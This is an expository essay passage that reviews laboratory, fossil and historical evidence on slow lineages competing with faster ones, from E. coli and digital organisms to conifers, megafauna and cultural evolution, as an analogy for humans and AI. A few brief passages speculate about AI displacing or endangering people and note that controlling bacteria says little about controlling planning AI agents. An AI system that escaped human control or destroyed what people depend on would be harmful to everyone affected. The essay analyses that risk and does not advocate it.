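A lineage can also adapt faster without mutating more, if better improvements are available to it. Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, found an example in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment. The laboratory freezes samples throughout the experiment, so they could revive bacteria from generation 500 of one population when they already knew which lineage would take over in the next thousand generations.

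Two bacteria from the lineage that would eventually win were 6.3% less fit than two from losing lineages. If that gap had stayed the same, the eventual winners would have died out in about 350 more generations.

To test whether the winners had just been lucky, the researchers started ten new populations from each of the four bacteria and let them evolve separately for 883 generations. The first useful mutations to spread helped the winners' descendants more, but only by 1.8 percentage points, so they were still about 4.5% behind. By the end they were ahead by 2.1% on average, although not every descendant of a winner could beat every descendant of a loser.

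The winners did not mutate faster. The researchers sequenced four bacteria from each side and found 16 new mutations among the winners and 15 among the losers. The winners did better partly because of how mutations combined. The losers carried an early mutation in the gene *topA* that helped them at first but made later changes to another gene, *spoT*, nearly useless. *spoT* mutations appeared in 6 of the 20 populations that came from winners and in none of the 20 that came from losers.

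This is the strongest laboratory evidence for the displacement argument. The lineages shared one flask and one food supply, and the leading lineage disappeared because the other improved faster. People who are better than AI at some job today can't count on keeping that lead if they and AI compete for the same work.

The experiment also shows that early speed can be a poor guide to later speed. All four bacteria descended from the same ancestor, so the future losers must have gained more fitness during the first 500 generations. Someone who predicted the winner from those gains would have picked the wrong lineage. AI's rapid progress over a few years is similarly weak evidence of how fast it will improve later.

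### Survival of the flattest

The fastest replicator in a population can lose to a slower one when the mutation rate is very high. Claus Wilke and four colleagues showed this in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), using small computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processing time. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. After 1,000 generations, the populations with the lower mutation rate tended to replicate faster.

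The team then chose the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed and let each pair compete. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) reports that one program replicated at least 50% faster than the other in every pair, and more than ten times faster in two. The faster programs won at low mutation rates, but at high enough rates the slower ones drove them extinct in all 12 pairs.

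The slower programs won because more of their mutated offspring still worked. In Wilke and Adami's simplest model, a strain grows at the rate

σ × e^(−αμ)

where σ is how fast it replicates, μ is the average number of mutations per copy, and α is the chance that a mutation is fatal. Suppose strain A replicates 10% faster than strain B, but 40% of A's mutations are fatal and only 20% of B's. The two grow equally fast when μ = ln(1.1)/(0.4 − 0.2), or about 0.48. Above that rate, B wins. Biologists picture A on a high, narrow peak, where a small step in any direction means a long fall, and B on a low, flat hill, which is why they call the effect survival of the flattest.

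A slower strain needs an extreme mutation rate to beat a much faster one. By the same formula, a strain that replicates ten times faster loses only above 2.9 mutations per copy, even if all its mutations are fatal and only a fifth of its rival's are. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) repeated the experiment with more varied starting conditions in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* and confirmed the effect. But the slower programs needed about 2 mutations per copy on average to win, compared with 1.4 in the original study. RNA viruses, which mutate faster than almost anything else alive, usually have about one or fewer, so Comas and colleagues doubted that the result applied to them.

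Two years later, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, found the effect in a real virus. They compared two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. One population replicated faster, but a harmful mutation reduced its fitness about seven times as much on average. The faster population won under normal conditions, but the more robust one won when the researchers added enough of a mutation-causing chemical, even though the fastest individual viruses were in the other population. The reversal required the chemical, so this result is compatible with the doubts of Comas and colleagues about viruses at their natural mutation rates.

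Both competitors in each contest faced the same mutation rate, so these experiments don't show that a slowly changing population beats a fast-changing one. Rapid change in AI, by contrast, doesn't make human genes mutate faster. Computers also copy files almost perfectly, so the effect would matter mainly among AI systems that rewrote themselves with many errors, where a sturdy design could outlast a faster one. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports a hint of this, as fatal mutations became rarer while its networks evolved at a high mutation rate.

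### Worms against an evolving parasite

The populations in these contests competed for the same resources. *Running with the Red Queen* (Morran, Schmidt and colleagues, 2011) instead describes a contest between a host, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and a parasite, the bacterium *Serratia marcescens*, which can kill a worm within 24 hours of being eaten. Some worms could only fertilize themselves, some could only reproduce by mating with another worm (outcrossing), and some could do either. The researchers used a chemical to cause mutations in five populations of each kind and kept each population under three conditions: without the parasite, with a parasite that never changed, and with one that could evolve. To make the evolving parasite deadlier, they bred it only from bacteria that had killed a worm within a day.

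All five self-fertilizing populations that faced the evolving parasite died out within 20 worm generations. No other population died out during the 30 generations of the experiment.

Self-fertilizing worms survived the unchanging version of the parasite, so the extinctions depended on the parasite's adaptation. But the parasite also became more infectious in the populations that could outcross, and those worms adapted in response. The populations that always outcrossed ended up less vulnerable to their parasites than they had been at the start. Among the self-fertilizing worms, the death rate more than tripled in ten generations, because with so little recombination they had too little genetic variation to adapt.

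The worms that could either self-fertilize or outcross increased their outcrossing rate from 20% to over 70% within eight generations of exposure to either parasite. The rate then fell where the parasite stayed the same, but remained high where it kept evolving. So a slowly evolving population can become more evolvable under pressure if it can still produce new combinations of genes. The disadvantage of outcrossing is that some of the offspring are males, which cannot bear young.

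Sex is not always such an effective defense. Morran and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which worms that mostly fertilized themselves neither gained significant resistance to an evolving parasite over 48 generations nor outcrossed more. They suggest that those worms had less genetic variation or a milder parasite. Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, concluded that only a very harmful parasite keeps outcrossing common. But Auld, Tinkler and Tinsley (2016), in *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites*, found a benefit of sex outside long-running laboratory cultures. They bred water fleas from wild-caught mothers and exposed the offspring to parasites collected from the same population a year later. Sexually produced offspring were twice as resistant as asexual ones.

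### How the experiments compare with humans and AI

| Experiment | Populations | Shared resource | Conditions | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chao and Cox | Mutator and normal *E. coli* | Glucose | Constant | Mutators win unless very rare |
| Giraud and colleagues | Mutator and normal *E. coli* | Mouse gut | New at first, then familiar | Mutators win but lose unused abilities |
| Woods and colleagues | Two lineages of *E. coli* | Same flask and food | Constant | The more evolvable lineage overtakes |
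| *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* | Two digital populations | Processing time | Low to high mutation rates | The slower replicator wins at high rates |
| Sanjuán and colleagues | Two populations of one virus | Host cells | With or without added mutations | The slower replicator wins with enough added mutations |
| Morran and colleagues | Worm and parasite | None; the parasite kills worms | Parasite absent, fixed or evolving | Only self-fertilizing worms facing an evolving parasite die out |

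Only the worm experiment involved two species, and they were enemies rather than competitors. In the other experiments, the competitors needed almost exactly the same things, which is when the slower side is least protected according to the competition equations. None of the six experiments tested a fast and a slow species that overlap only partly in what they need, which is probably closer to the situation of humans and AI. We also can't infer from these experiments how many AI generations displacement would take, because one new AI model may differ from the last by far more than a bacterium differs from its parent.

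Flask experiments also leave out foresight and institutions. The losing lineage in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment could not reject a mutation on the grounds that it would block a better one later. Bacteria also can't agree to ration a rival strain's glucose, whereas a government can ration electricity or tax the companies that use it.

Neither population in the flask could deliberately control the other. The researchers could control the bacteria, although humans evolve far more slowly. They froze the bacteria, repaired their genes and decided which ones would reproduce. But bacteria can't work out what an experimenter wants and behave accordingly, so this control is weak evidence that humans could control AI. Experiments on language-model agents, which can plan, are a better test.

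## The fossil and historical record of slow lineages facing faster ones

The longest-running laboratory populations have competed for a few decades. In the fossil record, some fast and slow lineages shared habitats for more than 100 million years, though they often needed only some of the same resources. But nobody controlled the conditions in nature or chose these cases at random.

### How the record can mislead

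The cases below can help explain what protected or doomed a slow lineage, but the proportion of survivors among them doesn't show how often slow lineages survive. These cases are well known because they left good fossils or because people witnessed them. Slow lineages that lasted, such as horseshoe crabs and ginkgo trees, come to mind easily because they are still here. If 100 slow lineages each met a faster competitor and 90 died out, a book about living fossils would describe the other ten and make slowness look safe. There is also an opposite bias, because an extinct mammoth attracts more research than a mouse that survived.

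One group can also replace another without competing with it. Mammals took over many of the dinosaurs' ways of life after an asteroid impact wiped out all dinosaurs except birds. Counts of fossil species would show dinosaurs falling and mammals rising, much as they would if mammals had outcompeted the dinosaurs. A good case for competition needs evidence that the two groups lived in the same places at the same time and used the same resources.

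When paleontologists call a group fast, they often mean its diversification rate, which is the rate at which it produces new species or genera minus the rate at which it loses them. This differs from the speed of adaptation, because a new mountain range can split one species into two that go on living in much the same way. A single species can also adapt a great deal without ever splitting.

### Bryozoans that lose most of their contests

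Bryozoans are colonies of tiny animals that filter food from seawater. Many grow as crusts on rocks and shells, and when two colonies meet, one may grow over the other. The crusts can fossilize in place, so paleontologists can see which colony won.

Two groups of bryozoans, cyclostomes and the younger cheilostomes, have lived side by side for about 150 million years. *A faster paced world?* (McKinney, 1993) noted that cheilostomes typically have larger mouths and stronger feeding currents, which may explain why they seem to grow faster. *When fossil clades 'compete'* (Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues, 2021) found that cheilostomes also produced new genera at a significantly higher rate than cyclostomes during the Cretaceous (145 to 66 million years ago).

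*One hundred million years of competitive interactions between bryozoan clades* (McKinney, 1995) reports that cheilostomes, the faster group, won about 66% of the contests in which one colony overgrew another, and that this share stayed roughly the same for the whole 100 million years. If cheilostomes had been pulling ahead in an arms race, their share of wins should have risen. Either both groups improved in step, as in a Red Queen race, or neither became much better at overgrowing the other, and the win rate alone cannot distinguish between these.

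Cheilostomes became more diverse than cyclostomes. Lidgard and colleagues estimate that they began to outnumber cyclostomes in species within the average local community 85 to 75 million years ago, and in genera worldwide 77 to 69 million years ago. But cyclostomes still live in every ocean, even though they have been losing most of their contests with cheilostomes for longer than primates have existed.

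In *Clade Perseverance From Mesozoic to Present*, the marine biologist David Barnes (2002) studied how cyclostome bryozoans persist alongside competing cheilostomes. He hung slate panels in the sea off Ireland and Antarctica and counted the larvae that settled. Both groups settled in similar numbers but at different times. In Ireland, cyclostomes peaked in May and cheilostomes in July. The early arrivals got the empty space, and although cheilostomes covered more of it six months later, many cyclostomes had had time to reproduce by then. Contests between living colonies also often end in a tie, in which neither overgrows the other, and this is enough for a colony that only has to survive until it releases its larvae.

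Cheilostomes were usually superior to cyclostomes, but results varied a lot by place. Cyclostomes won 44% of their encounters with cheilostomes at the Irish site and only 10% at the Antarctic one. Cyclostomes also recovered sooner from the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous. Cheilostomes needed more than 5 million years, and perhaps 25 million, to regain their earlier abundance.

Competition between colonies is a less certain cause of the worldwide change. In *Competitive displacement among post-Paleozoic cyclostome and cheilostome bryozoans*, Sepkoski, McKinney and Lidgard (2000) reproduced the history with a competition model much like the Lotka–Volterra equations, using each group's diversity in place of population size, but only by adding a mass extinction at about the right time. In their model, cyclostomes lost diversity slowly because their extinction rate was low, which suggests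 that a lineage can make up for producing few new forms by rarely losing the ones it has.

Lidgard and other colleagues later tested the idea more directly, using 40,190 fossil records to see whether changes in the rates at which one group gained or lost genera helped predict later changes in the other's. The rate at which cheilostomes produced new genera did not detectably predict anything about cyclostomes, and neither did the mix of species in local communities. The best-supported link was between the two groups' extinction rates, which probably tended to rise together. That looks more like both groups suffering under the same conditions than like one benefiting from the other's losses. There was weaker evidence that cyclostomes produced more new genera when more cheilostome genera died out, as we would expect if the groups competed.

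The earlier result shows that competition could have produced the pattern, but the later one shows that its effect is hard to find in the data. The test compared only 33 time intervals, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Conifers and flowering plants

Conifers dominated forests worldwide before flowering plants spread in the Cretaceous. In 1989 the ecologist William Bond compared conifers to the tortoise and flowering plants to the hare. He argued that competition between seedlings decides which group dominates, and that conifers survive mainly where cold or poor soil slows the growth of flowering plants.

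Later research on plant physiology, which Lusk reviews in *Conifer–Angiosperm Interactions*, supports much of this account. Water moves through a conifer's wood in narrow tubes. Many flowering trees have wider ones, and a tube twice as wide carries about 16 times as much water, because flow increases with the fourth power of the diameter. More water allows more leaf area and faster growth. But when sap freezes, air bubbles form, and in wide tubes they are more likely to expand on thawing and block the flow. At the tree line in Tasmania, a single freeze and thaw reduced the stems' capacity to carry water by 17% to 83% in flowering plants and by no more than 12% in conifers.

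Poor soil also favors slow-growing conifers. Most conifers keep their leaves for more than two years, so they lose fewer nutrients than trees that replace their leaves sooner. Coomes, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *The hare, the tortoise and the crocodile*, likewise place conifers mainly in less productive habitats. In some temperate forests, conifers also live so much longer than their competitors that they can go many years without producing a surviving seedling. Conifers can therefore persist without speeding up, but this depends on conditions that cancel their faster competitors' advantage.

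A slow lineage can survive in a refuge and still lose a great deal elsewhere. In *The rise of angiosperms pushed conifers to decline during global cooling* (2020), Condamine, Silvestro and colleagues analyzed conifer fossils together with family trees built from the DNA of living species. They found that conifer extinction rates rose 110 to 100 million years ago and have stayed high since. The rise of flowering plants explained these rates better than climate change or the passage of time alone. In their account, competition pushed conifers out of the warm tropics.

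Botany One's *Flowering plants spelled the end of gymnosperm dominance* reports Condamine's guess that conifers diversified slowly even before flowering plants ended their dominance, because they grow slowly and mature late, which limits their potential to adapt. Of the evidence on conifers, this guess comes closest to addressing adaptation speed. The rest is about how fast seedlings grow and how fast species multiply.

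The timing is a problem for the view that flowering plants outcompeted conifers. According to Berendse and Scheffer's *The angiosperm radiation revisited* (2009), flowering plants still made up only 5% to 20% of local floras 105 million years ago, when conifer extinction was already rising. They could have been serious competitors in some habitats by then, but hardly in most. A group can also have many species without dominating a forest. *The stepwise rise of angiosperm‐dominated terrestrial ecosystems* describes Colombian fossils from the last few million years of the Cretaceous in which flowering plants were the most varied group, while conifers and their relatives apparently still dominated the canopy.

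Other old plant groups had different fates. Birks (2020), in *Angiosperms versus gymnosperms in the Cretaceous*, contrasts conifers with ferns, most of whose living species come from a burst of diversification that followed the rise of flowering plants. Forests of flowering trees may have given ferns new places to live. *Insights on the persistence of pines (Pinus species) in the Late Cretaceous* notes that the Bennettitales, a group of seed plants that resembled cycads, died out, as did an entire conifer family. Bond could study only the surviving groups alive, so his tortoise analogy may make slow lineages look safer than they were.

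Birks counts 627 living conifer species, and *Gymnosperm Resprouting* reports more than 350,000 species of flowering plants. Flowering plant species therefore outnumber conifer species by over 500 to one, yet conifers still cover much of North America and Eurasia. Whether flowering plants have displaced conifers depends on whether we count species, land or individual trees. A refuge for humans would be some activity in which AI's speed is no use, but a lineage can survive in a refuge and still lose everything outside it.

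### Moravec's marsupials

Moravec's example of displacement was the joining of North and South America. Land mammals crossed between the continents in growing numbers over several million years, especially after the Isthmus of Panama formed about 3 million years ago. Today 45% of South America's mammal genera descend from northern immigrants, while only 10% of the genera in North America, excluding Central America, descend from southern ones.

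Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, used nearly 20,000 fossil records to find out why the exchange was so uneven. They found that South America's native mammals had been dying out, which left fewer to move north. Native diversity fell by 52% between the late Miocene, which ended 5.3 million years ago, and the following Pliocene, so half as many native genera remained by the time the exchange peaked. In the Pliocene, South American natives had an extinction rate of 0.32 per genus per million years, compared with 0.18 for natives of North America. Northern mammals did not move south at a higher rate than southern mammals moved north. In the Pleistocene, which began 2.6 million years ago, the estimates were 0.65 and 0.60 crossings per genus per million years, too close to tell apart. Northern immigrants also did not diversify significantly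 faster in their new home than southern immigrants did in theirs.

Most of these extinctions came before the large wave of immigrants, whose diversity in South America increased fourfold in the Pleistocene. Carrillo and colleagues mention several possible causes, including a cooler, drier climate and a meteorite impact in Argentina about 3.3 million years ago, around when 37% of the genera in that region disappeared. They also think northern predators may have contributed. If so, the deer and camels that came from the north had an advantage because they had evolved alongside placental carnivores such as cats and dogs, which South America's hoofed mammals had never lived with.

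The native predators fit Moravec's story even less well. Sparassodonts, relatives of marsupials, included fox-like hunters and a saber-toothed species. *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)* (Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti, 2022) found that their extinctions began to outpace the formation of new species about 17 million years ago, long before any northern carnivore arrived. The rates of extinction and species formation did not correlate significantly with the diversity of other predators, but they did correlate with the diversity of possible prey, the height of the Andes and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Small sparassodont species appeared faster than large ones but also went extinct faster.

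Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, compared the climates where fossils of the southern sabertooth and two northern ones were found. One northern species preferred different conditions. The other could have lived in a similar climate, but apparently not in the same region. The evidence is thin because the main comparison used only 28 fossil records across all three species.

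The Conversation goes further and suggests that both the sparassodonts and the native hoofed mammals were "already largely gone" and probably never met their supposed competitors. That claim is too strong for the hoofed mammals, since Carrillo and colleagues still count about 13 genera of them in the Pleistocene, when northern mammals were widespread. The fossils in that study come mostly from temperate lowlands, so nobody knows whether tropical mammals had the same history.

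Moravec was right that South America lost much of its native fauna, but the losses took millions of years, not the few thousand he gave, and competition is only one possible cause. Opossums, which are marsupials, still live there, and one species has spread as far as Canada. This evidence doesn't show that northern mammals adapted faster, so it would be a poor test of the argument about speed even if they had outcompeted the native mammals in every case.

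### Frogs that met a fungus

In the twentieth century, people spread a skin fungus around the world, partly through trade in live amphibians. This chytrid fungus can complete a generation in under a week, while many frogs take a year or more to mature. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues attributed declines in at least 501 amphibian species to the fungus, including 90 presumed extinctions. Of the species that had declined, 12% showed signs of recovery and 39% were still declining.

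In 2020, Max Lambert and colleagues objected that the data and methods were too weak to support the figure of 501, and that nobody knew how many species the disease had affected. Scheele's team replied that these critics had considered too narrow a range of evidence, and stood by the number. The dispute is about the scale of the damage. There is little doubt that the disease can eliminate whole populations, because biologists in Central America and Australia watched it arrive and frogs disappear within months.

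Unlike most parasites, the chytrid fungus has a reservoir in amphibians that tolerate it. Its short generation time probably mattered less than the lack of previous exposure among the frogs it killed. In 2018 Jamie Voyles and colleagues compared fungus samples from the outbreaks in Panama with samples collected about a decade later. The fungus was still as deadly, but some frogs had begun to return, and their skin secretions appeared to inhibit it better than before. At least some of the slower-evolving frogs seem to have adapted, although other species vanished before they could.

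Refuges helped here too. The fungus does badly in heat, and the armored mist frog of Queensland, which biologists had feared extinct, turned up in 2008 in a drier, sunnier forest, where it survived despite being infected.

### Large mammals that met human hunters

In the loss of the large mammals, humans were the fast side. Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues (2024) count at least 161 mammal species of 45 kilograms or more that died out in the last 50,000 years. Of 57 plant-eating species that weighed over a ton, 11 survive. Losses were heaviest in the Americas and Australia, where people arrived late, and lightest in Africa, where animals had lived with humans and their ancestors all along. (Neanderthals vanished in the same period, but they met other humans, who competed with them.)

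Humans breed about as slowly as elephants, so they had no great advantage in generation time. But their hunting methods changed quickly, because people could copy a better spear or a cooperative drive from one another within a lifetime. In South America, Luciano Prates and colleagues (2022) linked changes in the design of stone spear points to changes in the size of people's prey. Mammoths could respond through genetic change over many generations, or through whatever they managed to learn about people.

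Reproduction rate mattered at least as much as adaptation. In 2002 the ecologist Chris Johnson compared extinct mammals with survivors on several landmasses and found that species that reproduced slowly were at high risk whatever their size, and that large size was not itself the problem. The slow breeders that survived mostly lived in dense vegetation, and many lived in trees or were active at night, so hunters would have met them less often.

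An elephant population can grow by at most about 7% a year. If hunters kill 8% of the animals every year, the population shrinks by 1.6% a year and falls from 100,000 to under 100 in about 440 years. A deer population that can grow by 30% a year would still grow by almost 20% under the same hunting. If deer provide most of the hunters' food, the hunters can keep killing the occasional elephant until none are left, just as a disease that persists in one species can wipe out a rarer one.

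Some researchers blame the climate instead, because many of these animals disappeared as the last ice age ended. In 2021 Mathew Stewart and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to estimate how populations changed in North America. They found no lasting relationship between human and large-mammal numbers, but the mammals' declines correlated with falling temperatures. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models*, published in 2026, still calls the evidence for South America inconclusive. Giant ground sloths and the last native hoofed mammals disappeared there between about 12,900 and 11,700 years ago, while the climate was changing abruptly and people were present.

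Climate does not easily explain the worldwide pattern of large-mammal extinctions. Large mammals had survived many earlier ice ages and warm periods without comparable losses, and the extinctions came at different times in different places, often after people arrived. Mammoths survived on Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago, several thousand years after they had disappeared from the mainland. Humans were probably the main cause in most places, with climate making some populations easier to wipe out. How much each contributed in a given region is still uncertain.

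### Competitors, predators and diseases

The frogs and the large mammals died out because something killed them, not because something else ate their food. Biologists who study introduced species have found the same contrast many times. In 2003 Mark Davis reviewed the effects of new species' arrivals and found many well-documented extinctions due to predators and diseases, especially on islands and in lakes, but surprisingly few that he could attribute to competition. On Guam, an introduced predator, the brown tree snake, eliminated most of the native forest birds within a few decades.

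Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reported in 2008 that introduced predators have wiped out many native animals on islands, while competition from introduced plants has caused few extinctions of native plants. New Zealand has about 2,000 native plant species, and roughly as many foreign species now grow wild there, but only three natives have gone extinct. Many foreign plants have therefore established themselves without eliminating a native species, although they often reduce natives to smaller areas.

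Both reviews allow for a less comforting explanation, that competition may simply take longer to cause extinction. A long-lived tree can stand for centuries after its seedlings have stopped surviving, and biologists call the extinctions still to come an extinction debt. The fossil cases don't settle whether this explanation is right. Conifers have kept losing species for 100 million years, but cyclostomes have been the less diverse group for about 75 million years without dying out.

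If humans and AI follow the same pattern, AI that only competes with people is more likely to reduce their share of resources or roles than to drive them extinct. Extinction is more plausible if AI systems destroy something people need to live and can keep going without people. The pattern is a weak guide to timing, since an AI competitor might improve as much in a decade as a plant lineage does in a million years.

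The table compares the cases. "Dependence" means whether the faster side needed the slower one.

| Case | Faster side, and in what sense | Resource overlap | Refuge | Dependence | Outcome for the slower side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclostome and cheilostome bryozoans | Cheilostomes: growth and production of new genera | High: space and food | Earlier settlement, tied contests | None | Smaller share of diversity, but alive after 150 million years |
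| Conifers and flowering plants | Flowering plants: seedling growth and diversification | High: light, water and nutrients | Cold places and poor soils | None | Few species and little of the lowland tropics, but large northern forests |
| South American predators and northern carnivores | No evidence that either adapted faster | Possibly high, but they may rarely have met | None known | None | Extinct after a decline that began before the northerners came |
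| Amphibians and chytrid fungus | Fungus: generation time | None: the fungus infects their skin | Warm, dry places | On amphibians, but not on any one species | Up to 90 species presumed extinct, some others recovering |
| Large mammals and human hunters | Humans: cultural change in hunting methods | Low: humans ate the mammals | Dense vegetation, trees and activity at night | Low: hunters had other prey | At least 161 species extinct, with climate a possible contributor |
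| Native and introduced plants in New Zealand | Varies by species | Often high | Varies by species | None | Three native species extinct so far, others perhaps to follow |

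## Human cultural change: fast cultures, slow genes and rival populations

Mammoth hunters adapted faster than their prey because they learned from one another. Biologists use "culture" to mean whatever people learn from other people, including skills, beliefs, tools and rules. Humans have inherited both culture, which changes quickly, and genes, which change slowly, for at least two million years. Human populations with different cultures have also competed with each other, and some of those populations no longer exist.

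### How culture evolves

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson worked out much of the theory in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). They started from the observation that people copy selectively. A learner may choose the method that seems to work best, imitate someone successful, or do what most neighbors do. Each of these biases makes some habits more common and others rarer, and conformity also keeps neighboring groups different from each other. Learners often improve a little on what they copied, and the next learners start from the improved version, so a group eventually has techniques that none of its members could have invented alone.

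In the 1840s the Franklin expedition's two ships became trapped in the ice near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. All 129 men died, although Inuit had raised families in that region for centuries. The sailors were not stupid, but they had only a few years to work out what the Inuit had learned from earlier generations. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that social learning, rather than individual intelligence, let humans spread within 60,000 years over a wider range than any other land animal.

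### Cheap copying need not make anyone better off

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that a species may gain nothing from being able to copy behavior, even when copying takes little effort. He imagined an animal, the snerdwump, whose environment has two possible states, each of which calls for a different behavior. The right behavior adds b to an animal's fitness, and the wrong one subtracts b. Some snerdwumps learn the right behavior for themselves, but the effort uses up a fraction c of the benefit. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which takes no effort. In each generation, the environment resets with probability u, after which the two states are equally likely.

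If p is the share of animals that copy, the average benefit to a copier is

b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

Suppose b is 1, c is 0.5 and u is 0.1.

| Share who copy | Benefit to a copier | Benefit to an individual learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 89% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everyone | 0 | No such learners left |

Copying is very beneficial while it is rare, because almost every animal worth copying has just checked the environment. As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. Selection stops favoring copying when 89% of the animals do it. At that point the average benefit is 0.50, the same as before any of them copied. *The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009) calls copiers "information scroungers".

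In this model, the speed of culture does not benefit the average animal. Copying also becomes less useful when the world changes faster. If the rate of change, u, rises to 0.3, only 57% of animals copy, and at 0.5 or above none do. If AI makes working life change more often within each human generation, what people learned from their elders will become a less reliable guide.

Culture has clearly helped humans, so the model must leave something out. Rogers listed four possible omissions: snerdwumps don't prefer to copy successful animals, don't prefer to copy useful behaviors, can't improve on what they copied, and don't decide whether to copy based on how good the available information is. Suppose we add the last ability, so that every animal copies, checks effortlessly whether the behavior works, and experiments only if it doesn't. The average benefit then rises from 0.50 to 0.975, because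 the environment changes in only 5% of generations (half of all resets leave it as it was). In real life checking usually takes effort, and the more it takes, the smaller the gain.

Deffner and McElreath found that dividing the population into age groups does not by itself remove Rogers's result. But adaptation can improve a lot if animals with poorly adapted behavior tend to die young, because older animals are then worth copying.

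*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) applies the model to people who learn from AI. The table shows why this can be dangerous. AI systems learn much of what they know from people, so if people then copy the AI without checking, fewer and fewer of either learn directly from the world. People who test what they copy, as Go players can do with a program's moves, are much better off.

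### The leash

The biologists Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson argued in 1981 that natural selection on genes keeps culture "on a leash". Genes build the brains that learn culture, and if people learned things that badly reduced their reproduction, selection would change how they learn.

Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that culture now has more influence on genes than the reverse. Their best evidence of genes constraining culture is very old. Stone tools hardly changed for nearly two million years, and archaeologists suspect that the toolmakers' brains were the limit. Later, culture seems to have mostly shaped genes. Models suggest that human brains tripled in size because larger ones could hold more useful culture. Culture can also solve a problem before genes have time to adapt,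 which Waring and Wood call cultural pre-emption. For example, glasses weaken selection against poor eyesight. Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would have died, and may slightly increase the number of daughters who will need one themselves.

Their later work, *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, compares the two systems with a version of the equation that animal breeders use:

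change per year = h² × S / G

Here h² is the share of the variation in a trait that learners or offspring inherit, S is how far the chosen parents or teachers differ from the average, and G is the generation time in years. For genes, G is about 25 years. If people passed on a technique a month after learning it, culture would change 300 times as fast as genes, other things being equal. Perreault's measured rates give a much smaller ratio, presumably because people keep most of what they know for much longer than a month.

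Waring and Wood also predict that humans are turning from individuals who evolve by genes into groups that evolve by culture. Wood told the University of Maine that cultural evolution "eats genetic evolution for breakfast". Their prediction is far more speculative than the observation that culture changes faster than genes, but they propose ways to test it, such as measuring how much of the variation in people's reproductive success depends on the group they belong to.

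Rogers's model suggests that genes constrain some behaviors more closely than others. With the numbers in the table, the correlation between what snerdwumps do and what would be best for them is 0.56. If finding out for oneself used up 90% of the benefit instead of half, the correlation would be only 0.11. Genes keep a fairly close hold on behavior that people can easily test for themselves, perhaps including which foods to gather, and a very loose one on skills that are hard to work out alone, such as hunting techniques.

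Culture may have overtaken genes in shaping how people live, but human genes have not become less numerous. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* puts the world's population just before farming at about six million. It is now above eight billion, and each person carries a full set of human genes. Culture depended on people because, until recently, it could be stored in books but only people could read them and act on what they read. AI systems can both store culture and act on it, so culture's dependence on people may no longer protect them from displacement.

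### Milk and small families

Most mammals stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after weaning. Many people of European, East African or Middle Eastern descent keep producing it as adults. *Darwin in Mind* says there is little doubt that dairy farming created the selection for this trait, so the genetic change followed the cultural one.

Human genes adapted slowly to dairying. In 2022 Richard Evershed and colleagues reported milk residues in European pots from about 7000 BC onward. The main European gene variant for digesting milk appears in ancient DNA around 4700 BC and did not become common until about 1000 BC. Joachim Burger and colleagues had tested the remains of people who died in a battle in northern Germany around 1200 BC and found that only about one in eight carried the variant, compared with roughly nine in ten people in the region today. They estimated that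 carriers had 6% more surviving children per generation, which is very strong selection by the standards of human genetics. Even with that advantage, going from one in eight to nine in ten takes about 92 generations, or 2,300 to 2,800 years.

Meanwhile, people had found another solution in making cheese and yogurt, which removes much of the milk sugar. Farmers in what is now Poland were straining curds through pottery sieves more than 7,000 years ago. This alternative may be one reason the gene took so long to spread. Evershed's team found that famine and disease explained the gene's rise better than the amount of milk people used, perhaps because diarrhea from undigested milk is a nuisance to a healthy adult but can kill a starving one. The case is unusually well documented. Kasser, Lala and colleagues write in *Not by selection alone* that people often see the evidence for genes and culture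 evolving together as limited to a few examples like this one.

Culture created an opportunity for genes in the case of milk, but it can also work against their spread by reducing family size. South Korea's total fertility rate was about 0.75 children per woman in 2024. At that rate, each generation is little more than a third as large as the one before. South Koreans are mostly healthy and well fed, so a shortage of food is not the cause.

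A custom can spread even if it leads its followers to have fewer children, because people also learn from others besides their parents. Suppose couples who want small families have one child and all other couples have two. If children copied only their parents, the small-family custom would lose half its followers every generation. It holds steady if every two followers persuade, on average, one person outside the family. Boyd and Richerson suggested that the custom spreads this way because people with few children have more time to become teachers, managers and others whom many people imitate. The cost of housing and education surely matters too.

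Birth rates might still recover eventually. The Amish, a North American religious community with large families, grew from about 5,000 people in 1900 to some 400,000 today, and most of their children stay in the community. If that continued, large families would become common again, though more through a tradition that resists outside influence than through genes. So a fast-changing system, such as culture, can shrink a slow-changing one, such as a human population, without taking any of its food or space, and any recovery would take generations.

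### Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans arrived in large numbers. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) found in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* that the two populations used similar resources. Archaeologists have often assumed that modern humans outcompeted Neanderthals because their culture was more advanced.

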